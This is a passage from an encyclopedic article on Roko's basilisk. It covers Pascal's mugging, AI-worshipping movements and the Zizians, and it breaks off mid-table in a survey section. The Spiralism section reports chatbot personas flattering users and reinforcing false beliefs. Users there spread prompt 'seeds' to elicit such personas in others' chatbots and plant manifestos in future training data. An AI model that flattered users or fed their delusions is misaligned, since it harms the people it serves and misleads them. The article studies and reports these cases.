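Someone might accept all these objections and still be afraid, because there is a tiny chance that the objections are wrong and the punishment could be vast. This fear follows the same reasoning as Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about whether to give in to an absurd threat because the stakes are so high.

Bostrom's version, published in 2009, is a conversation between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon. The mugger offers to return tomorrow with double the money in Pascal's wallet. When Pascal doubts the offer, the mugger points out that even a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger is honest would make the deal worthwhile if the return were 2,000-fold. Each time Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger raises the reward, eventually promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal hands over his wallet. In Yudkowsky's version, from 2007, the mugger demands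 five dollars and threatens to kill a number of simulated people too large to write out in digits.

Pascal's mugging works because the mugger can easily name a bigger number, while the victim's doubt does not grow to match. Roko's appeal to 10⁵⁰ lives worked the same way. Even at odds of one in a billion, it leaves 10⁴¹ expected lives, which outweighs almost any ordinary consideration. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an AI that would give in to a mugger at odds of one in a trillion might rewrite its own goals to become immune to such muggings.

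People cannot rewrite their goals so easily, but philosophers and forum writers have proposed several ways to change the calculation. One is to limit how bad any outcome can count as, so that any threat becomes negligible if it is unlikely enough. Another is to let doubt grow with the size of the threat. If every tenfold increase in the threatened harm makes the threat at least ten times less believable, a bigger threat is never more persuasive than a smaller one.

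Robin Hanson offered a reason for that second approach. Very few people can decide the fate of vast numbers of others, so anyone told that they can should be correspondingly doubtful. Yudkowsky objected that a strict rule of this kind would make someone reject even excellent evidence that they could affect so many people. Philosophers still disagree about the right solution, although few recommend paying the mugger.

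The probability that a future AI will punish people for holding back is the chance that it exists multiplied by the chance that, if it exists, it punishes them. If the first is 50% and the second is one in a trillion, the result is one in two trillion. Defenders of the basilisk say the comparison with the mugger is unfair because the mugger claims magical powers, while an AI might really appear within a few decades. The difference is real, but it raises only the first probability. Rapid progress in AI can raise that probability a great deal without giving any reason to raise the second.

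### What nobody has proved

None of these objections proves mathematically that acausal blackmail is impossible. There is no complete formal theory of how an agent should make decisions so that nobody can profit by blackmailing it. UDT comes closest to the policy people would want, but Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to formalise the reasoning it depends on. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, also from 2015, treats ideal decision-making and precommitment as open questions.

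The difficulty is reasoning about what Soares and Fallenstein call logical counterfactuals. An agent deciding whether to refuse a threat has to consider what would happen if it gave in. If the agent is a computer program that will certainly refuse, this means considering something logically impossible, a little like asking what else would be true if seven were even. Under CDT, the agent avoids the problem by supposing that only its physical action changes, while everything the action does not cause stays fixed. That doesn't work when a predictor is involved, because an accurate prediction should change along with the decision. Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to diagram these logical links alongside ordinary causes, but it was unclear how to draw the links or how a change at one point should affect the others.

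The gap in the theory also counts against Roko's argument. Nobody has formally shown that TDT or UDT agents would give in to blackmail. If such agents did give in, many theorists would take that as a reason to look for a better theory. It remains an open question whether such a threat could work between two unusual agents with detailed knowledge of each other, but a person today would still need that knowledge to be one of them.

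Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles to the basilisk but would not describe them, in case somebody found a way around them. Readers cannot check objections he kept private, so they should give them little weight. The published objections cannot cover every possible variation. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for LessWrong users with this fear, describes newcomers who hear the usual objections and then ask about an edge case that nobody has addressed. But anyone who proposes a new variation still has to explain why the AI would do better by punishing than by bluffing.

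### Could people carry out the threat instead?

A variant from the 2020s makes humans the punishers, so it does not have to explain why an AI would want to punish anyone. *Overton's Basilisk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points to the Soviet Union and to Robespierre's Terror during the French Revolution, when new rulers hunted down people who had opposed them. A future regime might do the same with much more advanced technology, perhaps even recreating dead opponents to punish them. The essay concludes that it is safest to support any cause that might later become a test of virtue. Much of the essay is a complaint about progressive activism, but the argument does not depend on it.

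In one respect, this is more plausible than the original. People do take revenge when it gains them nothing, and a regime that punishes old enemies can frighten its present ones. This needs no unusual decision theory, because the victims are often still alive and the punishment works through ordinary cause and effect. Nor does the regime need to have announced a threat. The law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers in 1933 contained no penalty for voting against it, yet the regime later persecuted deputies who had done so.

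The risk of revenge by a future regime is still a poor reason to appease it. Terror and purges also destroyed loyal revolutionaries, and the essay itself describes movements turning on their own members. It also argues that human values shift more unpredictably than an AI's might, which makes it harder to know which cause to support. Someone who tried to please every possible future regime would face the same problem as someone trying to please rival AIs, except that rival regimes have actually existed. Without the technology to recreate the dead, a regime could carry out only ordinary political persecution, which is serious but lacks the limitless punishment that makes the basilisk so frightening.

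In another version, people deliberately build an AI to punish anyone who did not help, so the AI needs no motive of its own. Each builder might join for fear that others will finish the AI first, which somewhat resembles a prisoner's dilemma between humans. But this fear makes sense only if people already expect this particular kind of AI to be the one that gets built. Its makers would need to be able to create a superintelligence and control its goals precisely, and they would have to want to use that control to torture people who stayed out of the project. Anyone who believed such a group existed would have a strong reason to stop it, and could do so by ordinary means before the AI was finished.

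## Which movements have been organised around a coming AI?

Several small groups have formed around an AI they expect to arrive. The best documented is Way of the Future, the church Anthony Levandowski founded in California. It is the only one of the four described here known to have suggested that the AI would care how people had treated machines. Theta Noir is an art collective with rituals for a superintelligence it calls MENA. The Turing Church is a loose movement of transhumanists, people who want technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Spiralism grew up around chatbots in 2025, and its followers believe their AI is already here.

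| Group | What AI? | What would it judge? | What do members do? | How many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way of the Future | A superintelligence that will share control of the planet | Who was friendly to machines | No recorded meetings or rituals before it closed in 2020 | "A couple thousand", by the founder's own 2023 claim |
| Theta Noir | MENA, a superintelligence that writes its own code | No known test | Music, chants, gestures, performances | No known figure |
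| Turing Church | Godlike beings, human and artificial, in the far future | No known test | Write and talk, mostly online | No known figure |
| Spiralism | A chatbot persona the user already talks to | No known test | Share prompts, post manifestos, campaign for AI rights | Unknown, perhaps thousands of accounts |

### Way of the Future

Levandowski filed papers with the state of California in 2015, while he was working on Google's self-driving cars, to set up a nonprofit religious corporation with himself as chief executive and president. Its mission, according to Live Science's *Church that Worships AI God May Be the Way of the Future*, was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to better society through worship of it. The public heard of the church only in 2017, when *Wired* reported on the filings.

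Levandowski told *Wired* that by "god" he meant something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a being that makes lightning or causes hurricanes. He asked what else anyone would call such a thing. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) noted that the church's statement of faith rejected the supernatural. Levandowski took the title of Dean, with the power to appoint the board, and was writing a scripture called "The Manual". Liturgies and places of worship were to follow.

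The church's website described a "peaceful and respectful transition" in who runs the planet. Eternity News reported this as a handover from people to machines, but HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* quotes a passage in which control passes from people to "people + 'machines'", wording that would leave humans some share of control.

Way of the Future's website said it might be important for machines to see who was friendly to their cause, which suggests that machines might judge people individually. A machine could tell friends from everyone else only if somebody had kept a record of what they did. Levandowski also asked *Wired*'s interviewer, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" That question could be about humanity as a whole, since he did not say that the pets would be the people who had helped.

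Neither statement names a punishment, but commentators have supplied one. Western Sydney University's *Technology will never be a god* describes the church's idea as worshipping the god before its birth because that might be the only way to escape its wrath. *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, a commentary from the European Academy of Religion and Society, calls it a "fear-induced religion". "Livestock" is a menacing word, but the website's language reads more like an attempt to get on good terms with a future ruler than like fear of punishment.

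The church's reasoning also does not depend on Roko's decision theory. A machine in charge of the planet might use people's past friendliness as evidence of who would cooperate with it in future. That would give it a practical reason to favour those people, which the basilisk lacks. But a machine so much cleverer than humans could presumably find better evidence of loyalty than church membership, especially if people had joined to be seen joining.

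Many people doubted that Levandowski was sincere. One analyst told TechNewsWorld to expect a partnership with the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion. The same article raised the possibility that Levandowski's church was a diversion from the lawsuit in which Waymo, Google's self-driving company, accused Uber of using trade secrets he had taken. The lawsuit might explain why he talked to a reporter in 2017, but not why he founded the church, since he filed the papers in 2015, before he left Google in 2016. Others suspected a tax dodge, though he drew no salary from the church and eventually gave its money away.

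There is little sign that anyone practised the religion. Futurism's *True Believer* reported that the church never had a physical location, rituals or gatherings. It dissolved at the end of 2020, according to state and federal records described in Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski gave its remaining funds, which The Independent put at $175,172, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation. The balance had barely changed since 2017, so any members were probably not giving the church money. Levandowski said the Black Lives Matter movement had inspired him to do something with a more immediate effect, and that he still supported the church's mission.

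In November 2023 he announced on a Bloomberg programme that he was reviving the church. Business Insider reported his claim that "a couple thousand people" were already trying to build a spiritual connection with AI through it. Nobody else appears to have counted them. He now spoke of things that could see and know everything and might "help us and guide us", as the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein quotes him in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. In those remarks he did not mention who had been friendly to the AI.

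### Theta Noir, the Turing Church and a Mormon reply to the basilisk

Theta Noir started in 2020 as an album project. The encyclopedia entry *Theta Noir* classes it as a new religious movement. According to the entry, the group added symbols, videos, poetry and live rituals, and then, by 2023, launched an alternative reality game, a story that the audience takes part in across several media. The game came with an operating manual. The game makes the group's doctrine hard to interpret, because the same text may be scripture, art and a prop.

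Theta Noir's *operating manual for the Birth of MENA* describes MENA as a "soon-to-be-born" superintelligence that will guide people through the darkness. Members call its birth the ARRIVAL and are to prepare for it by learning gestures, chants and rituals, which are supposed to tune them in to messages MENA is already broadcasting from the future.

Like the basilisk, the group's future AI affects the present, but it sends guidance and threatens nobody. The group's journal is called *Symbiote*, after an organism that lives with another to the benefit of both. In a magazine report quoted by the journalist Mathew Ingram, an artist named Mika said the collective wanted to "project a positive future" and had tired of fear-mongering about AI. The collective hoped to build temples but had no big backers yet, and was looking for donors among people with money from the AI boom.

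In *Blessed by the algorithm*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2020) describes the Turing Church from its own writings. The closest thing it has to a doctrinal text is a 2018 book by Giulio Prisco, a writer and one of its founders. Prisco expects humanity's descendants to join godlike beings among the stars, build gods of their own and use advanced technology to resurrect the dead. He offers two models of God, one as intelligent life that gradually gains mastery of space and time, and the other as the operator of a computer simulation in which everyone now lives. Nothing in Singler's account makes resurrection a reward for having helped bring this future about.

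The second model has a precedent in the "Sysop", an AI imagined as a kind of system operator for the world, which Singler traces to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings. In 2002, eight years before Roko's post, Mitchell Howe wrote a Q&A about the idea that explained why "God" was a poor description of the Sysop. It would take orders from mortals and would not expect worship or a particular way of life, so anyone who accepted that description had no reason to appease it.

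Prisco is also involved with the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Lincoln Cannon, a leading Mormon transhumanist, writes in *Roko's Basilisk and Technological Theology* (2022) that the basilisk is a real danger in the way that Satan is. He sees both as projections of the human potential for evil, which comes from placing oneself above others. He associates good superintelligence with Christ, understood as a whole community whose members raise one another up, and thinks it would spread power where the basilisk would concentrate it. He argues that fear can move people to build the basilisk and hope can move them to build the good superintelligence. Believers who accept this view therefore have a religious reason to refuse the basilisk.

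### Spiralism, a movement for an AI already here

In spring 2025, many ChatGPT users began announcing online that their chatbot had woken up. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what these users did next. The chatbots kept writing about spirals, recursion and consciousness, so she called their characters "Spiral Personas" and the half-religious ideas around them Spiralism.

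Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, nearly always among users of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that an update on 27 March caused the surge. Many people blamed a release on 28 April that was notorious for flattering users, but Lopez points out that the surge came first. A memory feature announced on 10 April also came slightly too late to be the cause, unless OpenAI had been testing it widely beforehand.

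A typical user first posted an introduction on the persona's behalf, then a long manifesto in the chatbot's words. The user and persona called themselves a "dyad". Many users then took up a project. Some spread "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT, about half of her attempts worked. Others wrote "spores", files that let a user restore a particular persona later, sometimes on another company's model. Users also started forums, websites and campaigns for AI rights. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* puts the share of cases with a project at about 30%, which is hard to reconcile with Lopez's remark that projects were a very consistent development.

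Spiralists serve an AI being that they believe is already talking to them, and it rewards them with attention and praise. In a comment on her own article, Lopez wrote that most of them seemed energised and hopeful, and felt special for being part of a new era so early. She thought inflated self-importance was as much a motive as altruism, and her explanation does not include fear of punishment.

Many of the manifestos were explicitly meant to get Spiralist ideas into the training data for the next generation of models, and a few users kept documents online about a successor to present civilisation. People who do this are trying to influence what a later AI will be like, rather than to win its favour.

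Lopez calls most of these relationships parasitic, mainly because the persona reinforces the user's false beliefs, though she describes many cases as fairly benign and says it is still unclear what she was observing. Her sample includes only people who posted publicly. In *Persona Parasitology*, a later follow-up, Raymond Douglas observed that talk of parasites had been mostly descriptive, and used the biology of parasites to make predictions that could test it. Lopez also could not tell how far followers of Spiralism shared an ideology and how far their chatbots had merely settled on the same themes. One model writing to thousands of people could produce that resemblance even if those people were not organised.

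### Singler's case for calling it religion

Yuval Noah Harari argued in his 2016 book *Homo Deus* that new religions now come more from Silicon Valley than from churches and sects. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) starts from this claim. Singler's concept of implicit religion extends beyond organised groups to people who would deny having a religion. Her main example is LessWrong. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* she points out that its users set rationality against religion and the aims of "Goddists", and then produced Roko's basilisk.

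In 2019 Singler compared the forum with a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, which drew 50 to 60 people. The speakers there expected technology to end suffering and even death, and one told the young academics in the audience that writing journal articles was not enough. Singler called the speakers' outlook existential hope, and the reaction to the basilisk existential despair. Both can move people to act, but drastic action need not help the AI. Her examples of despair include a Twitter user who wrote in 2018 that they would choose to have no children if every child born from now on would suffer because of an AI like the basilisk.

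Singler explained the despair by adapting a phrase from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place". She argued that an AI is "mind out of place", and that people grow anxious when they perceive a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk is an extreme case because the mind does not exist yet and still seems to make demands. Her interpretation is plausible, but her evidence is thin. She mostly read the forum without taking part, and relied heavily on Yudkowsky's statement that the post had harmed some readers. At the conference, when she suggested that the search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded like talk about God, the participants strongly denied it.

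Her study of the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" has more data behind it. Singler collected 181 tweets that used it between September 2014 and October 2019. People wrote it when a video found an audience, when Spotify chose good songs, or when an app gave them a run of profitable work. The phrase took off in March 2018, after a Twitter executive quoted a driver for the ride service Lyft who had said it about a good day. Singler sorted the tweets into seven types, some of which overlap:

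| Type | Tweets of this type only |
|---|---|
| General or abstract | 54 |
| Success or failure in app-based work | 33 |
| Success or failure of the user's own posts | 31 |
| Quality of recommendations | 19 |
| Specific religious elements | 15 |
| Negative | 7 |
| Science fiction references | 3 |
| More than one type | 19 |

Of the 19 mixed tweets, 11 also had specific religious elements, such as prayers or altars. That makes 26 in all, or 14% of the collection. Only seven tweets from the same five years used "cursed by the algorithm". The writers had familiar ideas about how to win favour, including luck, virtue, money, prayer and a deal with the devil. One recommended thanking "the simulation" now and then because it might bring a blessing. But nearly all of them were talking about software that already decided who saw their work or got the next job, rather than an imagined future AI.

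### Does the religious label explain anything?

Two scholars of religion questioned Singler on this in 2023. Boss (2023), in *Reaching Through the Cloud*, applied the sociologist Émile Durkheim's theory that religion arises from collective effervescence, the shared excitement that binds a group around something sacred. He found no such excitement in the tweets. Their writers were isolated workers and creators competing with one another, and the experts who sold them advice on pleasing the algorithm resembled Durkheim's magician, who has "a clientele, not a Church". Boss also thought that talk of AI gods was convenient for companies because it hides the people who build and profit from the systems.

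Giulia Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, admired Singler's study but noticed that it never defines religion. She saw some merit in that, since it keeps attention on what people say. But it leaves open her question of whether the tweets belong to something new or show old religious imagery surviving in a new setting. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would count as a secular way of talking about a very powerful AI, which makes the label "religious" less informative.

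The label can also make a movement seem bigger than it is. Epstein calls the basilisk a larger and more influential belief community than Way of the Future, but it has no members or meetings, and few LessWrong readers endorsed the argument when surveyed. Other writers use the label to cast doubt on a belief. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on existential risk, argues that implicit religious narratives may lead people to overrate the danger of AI compared with that of climate change. That is a fair reason to check for bias, but resembling the Book of Revelation does not make a forecast wrong.

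Singler answers the charge that all this is only parody by arguing that online jokes and metaphors can accumulate until people cite them as a tradition, which makes a new movement look more legitimate. Theta Noir, which went from an album to rituals in about three years, fits this account quite well. In response to the same charge, Epstein points to sincere believers such as Cannon, who told him that the Christian resurrection and the technological singularity were "the same thing" in his mind. Cannon already had a religion, though, so he is better evidence that AI can enter an existing faith than that it creates a new one. Singler also warns that treating AI as filling a gap left by God can make religion look like a product of need alone, when desire, culture, aesthetics and the emotional pull of viral posts also shape it.

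The comparison with religion is most useful when it produces a testable prediction. If Durkheim was right, shared practice should hold a movement together better than doctrine does. Way of the Future had a founder, a creed and legal status but no gatherings, and it closed with almost all its money unspent. Spiralism had no founder and perhaps no common creed, but its followers practised it every day, and it spread within weeks. However, Spiralism fits Durkheim's theory imperfectly, because much of its practice involved one person alone with a chatbot, which looks more like Boss's clientele than a congregation.

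## What part did fear of future AIs play among the Zizians?

Ziz LaSota, the blogger at the centre of the group known as the Zizians, feared that future AIs would punish her. The fear shaped her thinking but explains little about the killings that made the group notorious. It also pushed her away from appeasement. Roko imagined a benevolent AI that would punish people for helping too little, but LaSota wrote that unfriendly AIs would torture her for trying to save the world, so placating them would have meant giving up. She concluded that a good person must carry on anyway.

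The Zizians are a small offshoot of the rationalist community whose members, mostly transgender or non-binary, combine veganism and anarchism with ideas from decision theory. Investigators link them to six violent deaths, three in 2022 and three in 2025. An anonymous critic coined the name, but the people it describes do not use it or regard themselves as a group with a leader. By early December 2026, none of the murder cases had reached a verdict.

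### What LaSota feared in 2016

LaSota gave her own account in *Net Negative*, a post on her blog, Sinceriously. It mostly concerns a 2016 workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California organisation that taught reasoning skills. She wrote it later, from what she called "old frayed" memories, when she was bitterly at odds with some of the people it describes. She called them Persons A, B and C because of a confidentiality rule. A commenter identified Person A as Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, and LaSota used Salamon's name in her replies. The conversations below are as LaSota remembered them.

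LaSota had started donating to MIRI in 2012 and planned to earn money through startups and give it away. At the workshop, a lecturer remarked that most people who entered the field of AI risk would probably be "net negative", meaning they would do more harm than good. She also heard an anecdote in which Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, urged MIRI to make deep learning safe because it would soon produce a superintelligence, then went to build AI himself when MIRI did not listen. LaSota recognised herself in the story. She feared that she had more determination than judgment, and that one day she would insist she was right while helping to destroy the world.

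When LaSota asked whether she would be net negative, Salamon said yes. Salamon later explained that LaSota would most likely do a little good, but that the worst possible outcomes outweighed it. For example, someone with a 95% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected effect of about −4. LaSota thought the best possible outcomes mattered more. When she pressed for an example of the harm, Salamon mentioned a scandal that would damage the rationalist community.

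LaSota felt "dazed" and "sad", slept for most of the day and woke up with a plan. If at least two-thirds of a small panel judged her net negative, she would leave the community for good. She would probably move to Seattle, change her name, live as an ordinary person and avoid reading anything the community wrote. In return, she wanted the panel to spend at least a full day evaluating her. She hoped to cut herself off from any influence on the "singleton", a single power, such as a superintelligence, that ends up controlling the future.

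LaSota's drastic plan came from her fear of causing a catastrophe, not from a wish to appease an AI. She would have had the same reason to leave if no AI could ever find out what she had done. She also had thoughts of suicide, but felt that timeless decision theory might oblige her to rule it out, because otherwise the panel might hesitate to give an honest verdict. At the time, she did not really believe that the theory applied between people.

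LaSota never carried out the plan. Salamon persuaded her to put off involving the panel and talked with her repeatedly for the rest of the week. LaSota found questions about her gender and sexuality intrusive but answered them because she thought the fate of the world might depend on it. Salamon eventually told her that a course in "circling", a group exercise in talking openly about feelings, would probably stop her from being net negative. LaSota agreed to take one and stayed.

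### Her basilisks, and why she would not give in

Basilisks take up only a few lines of the post. LaSota had told two friends and a CFAR staff member that she was "suffering from basilisks", and Salamon asked her about it. She treated the idea as an information hazard and refused to give any of them details, because she thought spreading it would be another way of being net negative. The passage is good evidence that she was distressed by 2016, but it does not show that Roko's argument was the cause, because she wrote of basilisks in the plural and did not describe any of them.

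The threat she described elsewhere, of torture by unfriendly AIs, is closer to the variants Yudkowsky said he had worried about than to the one Roko posted. An AI with bad goals has an obvious reason to want the people trying to prevent it frightened, since it would benefit if they became discouraged. Unlike the AI in Roko's post, it does not have to be both benevolent and willing to torture its own supporters. But it has no clear reason to carry out the threat, since a bluff would have frightened her just as much.

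LaSota argued that a good person would accept the punishment, rather than dismissing the threat as a bluff. In a comment under her post, she described someone who admitted doing wrong when their brain was "screaming" that they would suffer eternally for doing right. LaSota replied that she would do right even if the eternal suffering were real. She added, "If you would do evil in the depths of hell, you are evil."

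A person who refuses a threat to remove the motive for making it expects to be safer as a result. LaSota's comment, however, commits her to refusing even if the torture is certain, which makes her refusal a moral vow as well as a strategy. The vow could have helped her keep working despite the fear, but it gave her no reason to think the fear was unfounded.

LaSota applied similar reasoning to people. During the workshop, Salamon asked what she would do if Salamon tried to get her out of the community anyway. LaSota said she would retaliate, probably with a LessWrong post claiming that Salamon thought she was bad for the world because she was trans. LaSota was half surprised at herself, and wondered whether she had just threatened to make a false accusation. But she decided that if doing right always meant surrendering, the right side would always lose, and wrote that "deterrence was necessary".

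LaSota used a more elaborate version of this reasoning when deciding whether to publish her accusations against CFAR and MIRI. She suspected that Salamon had tried to identify likely whistleblowers in advance and make them harmless. If Salamon could predict what LaSota would do, then being the kind of person who publishes might have led Salamon to get rid of her years earlier. LaSota decided to publish anyway, because if everyone in that position backed down, the screening would always work. Her reasoning, which led only to a blog post, recognisably used the decision theory she had once doubted applied between people.

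In her comments, she also applied the idea where it no longer makes sense. She compared resisting a self-fulfilling prophecy to playing chicken against a universe with no visible driver. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Refusing to swerve can work because the other driver may see it and swerve first, but if there is no other driver, nobody can respond to the refusal.

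Press accounts have sometimes recast LaSota's fear as the more familiar fear of being tormented by a future AI for not helping to create it. The Nation (2025) asked how hard believers in the basilisk must work to bring the AI god into being and escape torment, and described her subgroup as "intent on solving Roko's basilisk". In her post, she instead wanted the world to survive and its future to be good for all sentient beings, including animals. She called meat-eaters "flesh-eating monsters" and feared that an AI built to serve their values would ignore everyone else's suffering.

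Mojave gave a less sympathetic account in *The Zizians*, an anonymous website written to warn people against joining LaSota. Mojave claimed that LaSota resolved her anxiety about basilisks by trying to become one, and that she supported holding "Nuremberg Trials" after superintelligence arrived to punish people for eating meat. Mojave conceded that LaSota did not write about this publicly, but also quoted better evidence, a pamphlet for a 2019 protest that said: "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it."

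Mojave, a hostile critic, took the builders of hell to be people who want a superintelligence but are not vegan. This reading fits LaSota's fears about animals. If it is correct, the pamphlet's threat resembled Roko's, in which a good power punishes people for their part in shaping the future. The pamphlet's threat was aimed at people who helped build the wrong future, whereas Roko's AI punished donors who gave too little to bring about the right one.

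### From a boat project to six deaths

In 2017 LaSota began recruiting people for the Rationalist Fleet, a plan to avoid the San Francisco Bay Area's high rents by living on boats. Mojave said it was meant to give people time to study while they stayed close to the community. The group sailed an old tugboat from Alaska to California, struggled to maintain it and eventually abandoned it. Mojave later counted at least nine people around LaSota who endorsed her ideas.

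Her relations with CFAR and MIRI broke down. She accused them of discriminating against trans women and of using donors' money to cover up sexual misconduct. When a reader asked for the basic facts of the alleged misconduct, she replied that accounts conflicted and that the sources were untrustworthy to varying degrees. CFAR stopped inviting her to its events after several staff members raised concerns.

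In 2019 she and three others protested at a CFAR reunion in Occidental, California, wearing robes and masks. Someone who was driving there recalled in a LessWrong discussion, *My Journey to the Dark Side*, that the protesters had blocked the entrance road with a vehicle while a class of fifth graders was still at the venue. Police treated the protest as a possible school shooting, sent a helicopter and searched for bombs. They arrested the four, who were unarmed. The protesters later sued Sonoma County over their treatment, and a court dismissed the case. One of them pleaded no contest to misdemeanour charges in 2026 and says they broke contact with the others in 2022, before the violence.

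Some of the group had moved into trailers and converted trucks on Curtis Lind's land in Vallejo, California. They allegedly stopped paying rent during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Lind sued them. Lind said that in November 2022 several people called him over to fix a water leak and then attacked him. The attack left Lind, who was 80, blind in one eye. He shot two people, and one of them died, the first of the six deaths.

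| Date and place | Who died | The case in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, Vallejo, California | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota, whom Lind shot | Two of Lind's alleged attackers face murder charges, with a trial due in January 2027 |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of a woman linked to the group | Prosecutors charged their daughter with two counts of first-degree murder in June 2026 |
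| 17 January 2025, Vallejo, California | Curtis Lind, whom someone stabbed outside his property | A data scientist linked to the group faces a murder charge |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of the group | Bauckholt's surviving companion has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty |

Two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of the group. Prosecutors do not dispute that Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian, but they argue that Lind's attackers are responsible because they provoked him to defend himself. In September 2026, the Vermont case had its first hearing in more than a year, on what evidence the two sides must share.

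None of the reported charges against LaSota are for any of the six deaths. She disappeared in a supposed boating accident in August 2022. In January 2023, police looking for a gun in connection with the Zajko killings found her alive in a Philadelphia hotel and arrested her for disorderly conduct and interfering with their investigation. A court released her, and she failed to appear in December 2023.

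Police in Maryland arrested her in February 2025, after a landowner in Frostburg recognised her from news coverage. She faces state trespassing, gun and drug charges. A federal indictment from June 2025 adds a charge of possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty that November. In March 2026 her lawyer asked for an evaluation of whether she was competent to stand trial, and the judge granted the request. Fenton reported on 12 November 2026, in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*, that she would represent herself in the federal case.

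### Competing explanations of the violence

The four victims from outside the group were a landlord, a couple in their late sixties and early seventies, and a Border Patrol agent. None had any known connection with AI, so fear of a future AI does not explain why anyone would have chosen them. It might still have contributed indirectly by reinforcing the idea that one must never give in.

Mojave made a version of this argument at least two years before the first killing, writing that "Zizians do not think it is ever valid to surrender." By this reasoning, people should always fight bitterly to deter coercion, because giving in invites it. In the Vox article *The post-rationalist murder spree's so-called "cult" leader has finally been arrested. What?*, Aja Romano (2025) quoted the passage and credited it to a former Zizian. Mojave's website reads more like the work of an outsider, since some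 of its gravest claims are attributed to "someone familiar with the matter." LaSota's own remarks about deterrence are better evidence that she held some form of the idea.

Functional decision theory does not recommend fighting everyone who makes a demand. Suppose surrendering in a confrontation loses 1 unit and fighting loses 100. Always fighting is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than 99% of the confrontations that always surrendering would bring. It might deter a blackmailer who studies potential victims and wants easy money, but it will not deter police officers, who usually do not know a stranger's policy and can call for help if the stranger resists. Mojave similarly criticized the group for ignoring differences in power.

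The idea fits some of the deaths better than others. In Vermont, prosecutors allege that Bauckholt's companion opened fire on the agents during a traffic stop. A rule against surrender might produce that response, but so could panic or an ordinary wish to avoid arrest. Prosecutors allege that Lind was killed to stop him from testifying about the 2022 attack, a motive that requires no unusual decision theory.

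Romano counted the basilisk among the rationalist community's "fantastical thought experiments" and argued that LaSota turned such thinking into potentially dangerous mindsets. LaSota's writing does take ideas to extremes. But thousands of people have read about the basilisk and timeless decision theory without becoming violent, so the ideas alone cannot explain the violence. They may have made compromise look like a moral failure to a small group that already saw itself as surrounded by enemies.

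Isolation could explain how such a group formed. Mojave accused LaSota of urging recruits to leave partners and friends, using jargon that cut them off from outsiders, and telling them they were morally inferior to her. According to Mojave, LaSota taught that each half of the brain is a separate person, that only about one human in 400 is good in both halves, and that she was one of those few. Mojave wanted to discredit her, but later reports support part of this account. Bauckholt left a job as a trader in 2023 and cut off friends that autumn, and the other person in the car did the same in May 2024. But they may have withdrawn by choice, and the reports do not establish that LaSota told them to.

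The group also experimented with sleep deprivation, which can impair judgment and make people more suggestible. Mojave blamed this practice and LaSota's influence for the 2018 suicide of one of her associates. LaSota disputed this, writing that her associate had not followed the practice correctly. The death is a serious reason to think that life around LaSota was dangerous for vulnerable people. It is much weaker evidence about the killings, which began more than four years later, because no published account shows that the people accused were short of sleep at the time.

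Court records raise the possibility of mental illness but do not settle it. LaSota's lawyer requested the 2026 evaluation because LaSota could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. A defendant in the 2022 Vallejo case was also unfit to stand trial for a time. But competence concerns whether a defendant can understand and take part in the case now, not what they were thinking when a crime took place. Defendants must normally be competent before they can give up a lawyer, so the decision to let LaSota represent herself suggests that the court did not consider her too ill to stand trial. Her extensive published writing about her own distress is not a diagnosis, and it cannot explain what other people allegedly did.

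Personal grievance explains the choice of victims better than any of these. Lind had sued the group for rent and killed Borhanian, and was expected to testify against two of its associates. The Zajkos' daughter and LaSota reportedly grew close in 2022 over their grief for Borhanian and a desire for justice, which might help explain hostility towards Lind. But the daughter's parents had no known part in Borhanian's death, and the motive for their killing remains unclear. Grievance explains the Vermont shooting least well, since the agents stopped the car for an immigration check and had no known history with either person in it.

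## How common is politeness to AI as insurance, and could it work?

In a December 2024 survey, about one AI user in eight said they were polite to AI in case of a robot uprising. This is the best available figure for precautionary politeness, but it probably overstates how many people expect a machine to remember them, because the question invited joking answers. Politeness is unlikely to work as insurance. Later AI systems learn from text about people, but a private "thank you" has little chance of reaching one with the user's name attached.

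### Where the 12% comes from

Future, the publisher of the technology sites TechRadar and Tom's Guide, surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. Two figures for fear of an uprising, 12% and 18%, have circulated since. Both are correct, but the 12% is out of all AI users and the 18% is out of polite American users. The first four rows below come from TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, and the last two are calculated from them by multiplication.

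| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 510 | 518 |
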